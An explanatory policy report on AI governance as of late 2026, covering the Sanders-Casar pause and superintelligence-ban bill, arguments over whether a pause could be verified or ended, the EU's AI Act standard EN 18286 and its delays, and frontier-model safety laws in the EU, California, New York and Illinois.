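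The bill had not become law by December 2026. In November both versions were still in committee, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

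They may have better prospects then. Landes writes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control. But President Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Some campaigners for AI safety also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told reporters that "a more measured approach is necessary".

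Sanders also cites local votes as a sign of public support. In his December speech he said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had backed a moratorium or limits on new data centres. Landes gives a lower count, in which about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed, and attributes the votes mainly to concern about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Most of the measures passed on either count, but a vote against a local data centre does not necessarily show opposition to superintelligence.

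### The argument that a pause would not work

Many opponents of a pause accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but argue that a pause would fail for four reasons: rivals would carry on, nobody could check compliance, nobody could say when to resume, and progress would jump once the pause ended. If either of the first two is true, a pause would restrain only the developers honest enough to observe it. The other two would be problems even if every developer complied.

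Both sides made many of these arguments in September 2023, in an online debate on pausing AI held by the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a realistic pause would not be international, and that development would shift to countries outside it. The Sanders-Casar bill is open to this objection because its domestic pause would begin at once, while agreements with other countries would come later, if at all. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had resisted a mandatory domestic pause for this reason.

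The best reply is that some rivals say they would stop if the others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* collects several such statements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, firmly backed trying to slow down, provided other countries joined in.

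If they mean it, the race is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which everyone would rather stop together than race but nobody wants to stop alone. Players in an assurance game will keep an agreement as long as they trust the others to keep it, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, who have a reason to cheat because each gains by carrying on whatever the other side does.

However, these promises require nothing of the companies as long as nobody else stops, and companies cannot speak for governments. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests he would want to carry on even if China stopped. Sanders answers with a Cold War precedent. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had understood that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The example shows that bitter rivals can agree to limits, but Reagan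 and Gorbachev also agreed to inspections. Without a comparable way to check on each other, the United States and China would have little reason to trust a pause.

Compliance was a serious problem for pause proposals in 2023. David Manheim, who argued in the debate for strict international limits on AI, conceded that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate pause. The most detailed answer to this problem since then is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

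Verification would begin with the chips, most of which governments could trace because few companies make them. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only under monitoring.

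The limit on undeclared clusters is so low because it would make secret training slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in an actual training run, so 16 of them would manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone who wanted to cheat faster would have to obtain and link many more chips, which would make the project easier to find.

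The scheme becomes less effective as training methods improve. If researchers learned to get the same abilities from a hundredth of the computation, those 16 chips could finish the training in less than three weeks. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. That ban is much harder to enforce, because a small team can do much of the research with a whiteboard and a few chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which are less dependable than counting chips.

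The drafters admit that their treaty has other drawbacks. Inspections could leak sensitive information, the United States would give up its lead in AI, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They still consider the treaty better than a race to superintelligence. The draft gives good reason to think that compliance could be checked, but checking would be intrusive and governments have not yet built the system to do it, which is roughly what *Pacing the Frontier* asks them to build.

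Even a verified pause needs a way to end. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause could become indefinite. The 2025 statement does little to address that risk. Requiring broad scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence is sensible, but the statement gives no way to tell when that consensus exists, and a determined minority of scientists could perhaps withhold it forever.

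The Sanders-Casar bill's condition for ending the pause is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a department has its staff and has published its rules. But the department could meet both requirements even if no one had learned how to control a more powerful system. An administration could also end the pause quickly by rushing out weak rules if it opposed the law, or prolong it by leaving posts empty if it disliked the AI industry.

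Supporters of a pause can reply that governments already keep products off the market without naming a date. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until trials satisfy the regulator, and few people think the regulator should have to announce that date in advance. The bill would set up a similar system after the pause. Stan writes that companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Regulators would then decide about one system at a time, without having to say when the whole industry may resume.

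This is a good answer for systems a little more capable than current ones. It is less convincing for superintelligence. Drug regulators know what a successful trial looks like, but AI researchers have no agreed test for a system that may be smarter than its testers. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by making the ban permanent unless a later Congress lifts it.

Belrose's other main objection was that progress would jump after a pause. A ban on large training runs does not stop companies from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use everything that accumulated during it, which researchers call an overhang. If the computation available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, developers could increase it sixteenfold in a single step after a two-year pause. Without the pause, they would probably have built several models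 along the way and could have found and fixed problems in each.

One reply is to pause more than training. The data-centre bill would stop companies from building data centres, and MIRI's treaty covers chips and research as well as training. Even for a pause on training alone, the sixteenfold figure is probably too high, because companies buy chips to build and sell better models, and would buy fewer if the law forbade them to train them. A regulator could reduce the jump further by raising the permitted amount of computation in small steps.

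The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause like the one in the 2023 letter, which covered only training and included no plan for restarting. A broader pause that ended gradually would largely avoid the problem, but it would cost more, require more inspections, and draw opposition from chipmakers and construction companies as well as AI developers.

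## How technical standards are written and gain legal force

The Sanders-Casar bill would have a regulator approve advanced AI systems one at a time, which it can only do with written criteria. The EU has been working on such criteria since 2021 for the uses of AI that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The first, a quality management standard called EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), took legal effect in October 2026.

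### From request to legal force

Since 1985 many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The procedure starts with a formal request. The Commission sent its AI request, known as M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the AI Act. In June 2025 it issued an amended version, M/613, to fit the final law. Under the request, the two bodies must report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

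Their joint committee, JTC 21, then drafts the standards in working groups. Working Group 2 wrote EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The Commission has seven non-voting observers in the committee, who explain the law to the experts and catch problems that would later force the Commission to reject a finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

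When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the text.

After a standard is published, the Commission compares it with the AI Act and with the Commission's own request. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 fits this last item badly because it is a quality management standard, which is almost entirely about the company. But the AI Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system, so the Commission could hardly have rejected the standard for covering one.

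If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. EU governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If CEN and CENELEC deliver a poor standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" to replace it, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

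| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023 (amended June 2025) | 0 |
| Drafting | JTC 21, Working Group 2 | Until autumn 2025 | About 29 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through national bodies | From late 2025 | About 30 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 | 37 |
| Adoption and publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 | 38 |
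| Assessment and citation | Commission | In effect 14 October 2026 | 41 |

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory* dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of legal effect. The Commission's final assessment therefore took less than three months, probably because its officials had been reading drafts for more than a year.

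Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. The provider must still show by other means that its system is accurate enough and that people can properly oversee it.

### What EN 18286 requires of a company

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, but mainly for those that provide high-risk ones. It sets out how to establish and maintain a quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its own work.

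Article 17 lists what the system must contain. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk, needs a written strategy for complying with the law, including a procedure for handling changes to the software. It needs procedures for design and quality control, for tests before, during and after development, and for collecting, labelling and storing data. After the sale it has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. It must also keep records and set out which managers and staff are responsible for each of these tasks.

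If the company then discovers that its software ranks older applicants too low, a working quality management system means that staff already know whom to tell, someone has the authority to withdraw the product, and an inspector can later see from the records when the company found out. A complaint might otherwise never get past the customer support desk.

The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, expects it to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). That is plausible, but the protection is indirect. Because the standard covers every sector, it cannot set a maximum error rate for ranking job applicants, and a company can follow careful procedures and still sell a mediocre product.

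### Two voluntary alternatives

Companies already had an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, when JTC 21 was drafting its own. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in full, and adopting this one would have saved a great deal of time. But the Commission decided that it did not meet the requirements of Article 17 of the AI Act, because the standard and the Act differ on what "risk" means and on what a management system is for.

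ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to a small minority, for example, the bank may judge this a minor risk to its business, even though it seriously harms the people refused. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, and customers may value the certificate, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

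The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company first decides who is responsible for AI risks, then works out where its systems could cause harm, finds ways to measure the risk, and decides what to do about it. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, an omission the Future of Life Institute criticised in its policy paper. The United States also has no general AI law that would reward a company for following the framework.

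The voluntary texts are faster to write. NIST finished its framework four months before the Commission sent its request. NIST's drafters did not have to match every clause to a statute or make the text precise enough for a company to rely on in a dispute.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, 23 months after its request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The second deadline was never realistic, since the Commission made it official in June 2025, two months after Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported that the two bodies did not expect to finish before 2026.

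The size of the job is part of the explanation. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes JTC 21 in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. He also blames scarce resources, a tight timetable, and the Commission's request for standards in areas with no established good practice. A committee can usually write down what the better companies already do, but Smith argues that for some of the AI Act's requirements, the experts had to invent good practice and agree on it at the same time.

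Late standards are also normal in the EU. Smith cites medical devices, machinery and a cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Compared with the six-year average, EN 18286 was fairly quick, even counting from the creation of JTC 21 in 2021, and the original deadline of 23 months was unusually short.

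In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would receive for information and final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

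These measures weaken the strongest argument for standards, which is that the people affected have tested the text before it takes effect. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard with a flaw that an expert had pointed out during the enquiry. Companies might then build their procedures around that version, and the Commission might cite it. Limiting the drafting group to experts who were already active also favoured those who had been able to afford regular attendance. Smith reports heated debates within the committee over working methods, participation rules and governance, which he attributes to a tension between speed and broad agreement.

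CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. National bodies could still stop a bad draft at the enquiry, but the shortcut made it less likely that a minority with a good objection would get the text changed in time.

EN 18286 went through a formal vote, according to its catalogue entry, so the six late drafts will be a better test of the shortcut. When European Parliament Research updated its page in late October 2026, all the harmonised standards for the AI Act other than EN 18286 were still in development, and there was no sign of a second citation by early December. CEN and CENELEC were therefore about to miss most of their third target too.

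### How late standards postponed the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The law did not make these duties depend on the standards, and a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that providers could develop high-risk systems without the standards.

In practice, complying with the AI Act without standards would have been expensive, because each provider would have had to work out what the law's general wording meant and then defend its reading to the authorities. Smith gives the example of the EU's law on radio equipment. Until a standard for certain cybersecurity duties was available in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for a costly outside assessment, whereas a standard would have let them assess their own products. Small companies would probably have suffered most under the AI Act, since they have fewer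 lawyers.

The EU therefore changed the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
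| AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports two official reasons for the postponement: the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Even with the standards ready, a government without an authority in place could not enforce much.

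Legislators wisely set fixed dates for the duties instead of making them wait until the standards are ready. JTC 21 works by consensus, so a determined participant can slow it down. Companies that dislike the duties would have had a reason to do so if each month of delay had postponed the duties by a month. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, but some remains because the EU has now shown that it will move the dates when standards are late.

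The postponement also has a lasting effect. The AI Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly, and the authorities are to judge this by type and model. A recruitment company that launches its software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements. Separate rules apply to systems used by public authorities. Among systems sold to private customers, the 16-month delay will leave more outside the Act for as long as their makers keep them largely unchanged.

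The episode complicates the comparison between standards and a pause. When the committee fell behind, the legal duties were halted, but companies did not have to wait and kept developing and selling high-risk systems.

### Standards and the pace of AI

Critics of rule-writing often say that committees cannot keep up with AI. One measure of AI's pace is the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the Commission's request. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026.

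Sixteen hours is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon. That is slightly more than eight doublings in 36 months, or one every four and a half months. At this rate, the horizon would grow about 36-fold in the 23 months that the Commission first allowed for the standards, and would double more than ten times in the four years that the Commission now aims for per standard. By the time METR evaluated Mythos, the Commission had been waiting for 34 months, and the national bodies had not finished voting on any of the standards.

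METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the 270-fold increase is a lower bound, and the true increase is unknown. The GPT-4 figure comes from a table that METR published before correcting its method in March 2026, and the correction lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon 270 times as long also does not make a model 270 times as useful or dangerous, because the tasks are mostly software work, which is a small part of what people do, and a model that succeeds half the time is far from dependable.

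Defenders of the standards reasonably reply that standards do not need to change as fast as models do. EN 18286 covers who is responsible, what a company tests and what it does when something goes wrong. A company selling recruitment software needed those procedures in 2023 and needs them now, whichever model it uses. If its supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, the procedure for handling changes should require the company to repeat its tests each time, so the same rules can apply to many generations of models.

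The reply is weaker for some of the other nine areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, most clearly cybersecurity. A list of attacks that a system must withstand can become obsolete when attackers get better models, and the committee would need months or years to revise it. Standards for human oversight may have a similar problem, because supervising a system that works alone for many hours and takes thousands of small steps is different from checking a program that ranks a list of names.

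The reply also does not help with the general-purpose models that METR tests. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission refers their developers to the code of practice instead. The EU's slow procedure has thus not begun for the fastest-moving part of AI, and its first result is for a part where slowness does limited harm.

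### Who writes the standards

JTC 21 is an obvious place to look for regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules in its own interest. Companies that will have to follow the standards help write them, and the AI Act leaves the writers much to decide. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and whoever writes the accuracy standard will largely determine what "appropriate" means.

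In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of EU AI standards. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

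The Commission told Anjinho that it holds no official statistics on how many of the experts work for companies. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent the experts a questionnaire, and the Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

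That result does not refute the complaint. "Independents" may include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor guide to influence, because a company that pays three engineers to draft text and attend every meeting can shape a standard more than ten academics who attend when their teaching allows.

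Helping to write standards requires years of meetings, and the Commission's evaluation found that the length and cost of the process were among the main obstacles for civil society. The EU covers much of this cost. Its average yearly grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, and a group representing small businesses received €1.65 million. But these sums have to cover standards of every kind, from toys to cement to AI. Individual experts can also apply to StandICT.eu, a programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people. That is roughly €8,000 each, which covers some travel and time but not a specialist's salary.

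The Commission defends industry's role on the committee by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a test takes people who build these systems, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a strong argument against those rules, but not against requiring disclosure, since an engineer can state who employs her and stay on the committee.

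In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public must have access to them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. That may be true of a nearly finished draft, but it is hard to see how releasing a list of participants and their employers would reduce sales.

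There is some evidence against capture. The organisation for small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, ANEC has experts in every working group, and a trade unionist leads the group on inclusiveness. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which companies could already use, and so forced them to accept a new standard. The best test would be to compare successive drafts with what each company asked for, but outsiders cannot do that while the minutes and working papers are confidential.

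In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, Anjinho acknowledged the Commission's efforts on monitoring and inclusiveness but wrote that important questions remained after its answers. One was whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open. Another, on which the court has not ruled, was whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

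On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and EN 18286 had by then been in legal force for six weeks. In October the Commission proposed a regulation that would make standard-setting more transparent and some standards free to read, but the European Parliament and the EU governments still have to agree on it.

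## Laws and codes for developers of the most capable models

In the EU, the AI Act and a code of practice cover developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All these rules require developers to explain how they handle severe risks, but only the EU's rules let a regulator take a model off the market because it is too dangerous.

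### The EU's duties and code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document its design and testing, give technical information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the Commission of these models, test them (partly by trying to make them misbehave), reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and guard the models against theft.

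The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, and the code of practice is meant to fill such gaps. The Commission's AI Office started the drafting in autumn 2024. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. The process took roughly nine months, compared with 41 for the standard EN 18286. It was faster mainly because the experts had to consider objections but, unlike a standards committee, did not have to resolve them.

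The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has the same duties, but must show the Commission by other means that it meets them.

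The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

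### California's two bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that was much stricter than its successor, SB 53, the law now in force. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, developers would have had to take several steps before training a model. They would have had to secure it against theft, make sure they could shut everything down promptly, and write a safety protocol stating when they would do so. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, they could not have released the model or put it to ordinary use.

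Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The table compares the main duties, using the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some expensive modified versions | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
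| Safety plan | Written before training, with enough detail for an outsider to check compliance | A public framework describing the developer's approach to ten topics |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer summarises its risk assessments when it releases the model |
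| Use inside the company | Same ban | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Accountability for statements | A senior officer signs an annual statement of compliance | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
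| Supervision | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

SB 53 dropped every provision that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. What remains mostly requires developers to publish information, but a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

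The duty to comply gives legal force to promises that companies could previously break freely, but it also encourages them to promise cautiously. A company that promises outside testing before every release can be fined for skipping it, while one that promises only to "consider" outside testing can hardly break its promise. The law limits this problem a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then see when a company weakens a promise, but the law does not prevent it.

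### What the veto and the expert report contributed

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

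SB 53 does not address his main objection. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, adds a revenue test that excludes more developers, and also applies regardless of where a system is used. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. A state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it cannot change them itself.

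Newsom could reasonably have thought that a crude threshold matters less when the law mostly requires documents. If such a law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time, whereas under SB 1047 it might have lost a product. Industry opposition probably influenced him too, though the veto message cannot show how much. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that SB 1047 set off major lobbying campaigns by technology companies.

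After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, in June 2025, strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report the following month, so the bill followed an approach that Newsom had in effect commissioned.

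They had also recommended more than the legislature enacted. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments based on the report. One would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Another would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have required them to have that ability. Neither is in the final law. Two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed even this lighter bill.

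### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have since followed it closely. New York started with a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState.

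According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but negotiated a replacement text, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was fair criticism of phrases like "unreasonable risk", but the new text resolved it by removing the ban instead of defining the risk. In both California and New York, the legislature voted to keep dangerous models off the market and the governor did not accept the ban.

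The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is distinctive in creating a permanent supervisor, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that is funded by charges on large developers and can write rules. The office may add reporting requirements as the technology changes, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to do this. This partly answers the complaint that statutes cannot keep up with AI, because the office can act without waiting for the legislature, though only to require more information.

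Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. It is not a safety licence, because the office that receives it does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the duty covers.

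Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Distinctive element | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations for systemic-risk duties | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
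| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers must follow their own published frameworks | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | A supervisory office that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Annual independent audit | Same as New York | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

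Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. This makes compliance cheaper, since a company can write one framework for all three, but it also repeats any gap in California's definitions in the other two laws.

### What a frontier auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed, largely revives the audit requirement in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It describes the auditor's assessment of a developer's "internal controls" in almost the same words. The borrowed wording is a little careless, because it requires the auditor to look at the staff responsible for "such implementation" without making clear what is being implemented. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as probably meaning implementation of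 the safety framework. The act also does not define "internal controls".

The auditor reads what the company has promised and what the law requires it to publish, then looks for evidence that the company kept its promises. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", where it deviated and why. Suppose a framework says that a model needs stronger protection once it can give expert help with a biological weapon. The auditor would ask for the test results, check whether the model could give that help, and find out whether the company added the protection before release.

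An audit under the Illinois law cannot show whether a developer's framework is strong enough. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that other people wrote, but an auditor under this law mainly checks a developer against its own framework. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive a clean report. The audit is still useful, because without it outsiders have to take the company's word that it does what it promised.

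*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tougher version, in which auditors would also judge the company against regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including its security and the models it uses only internally, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

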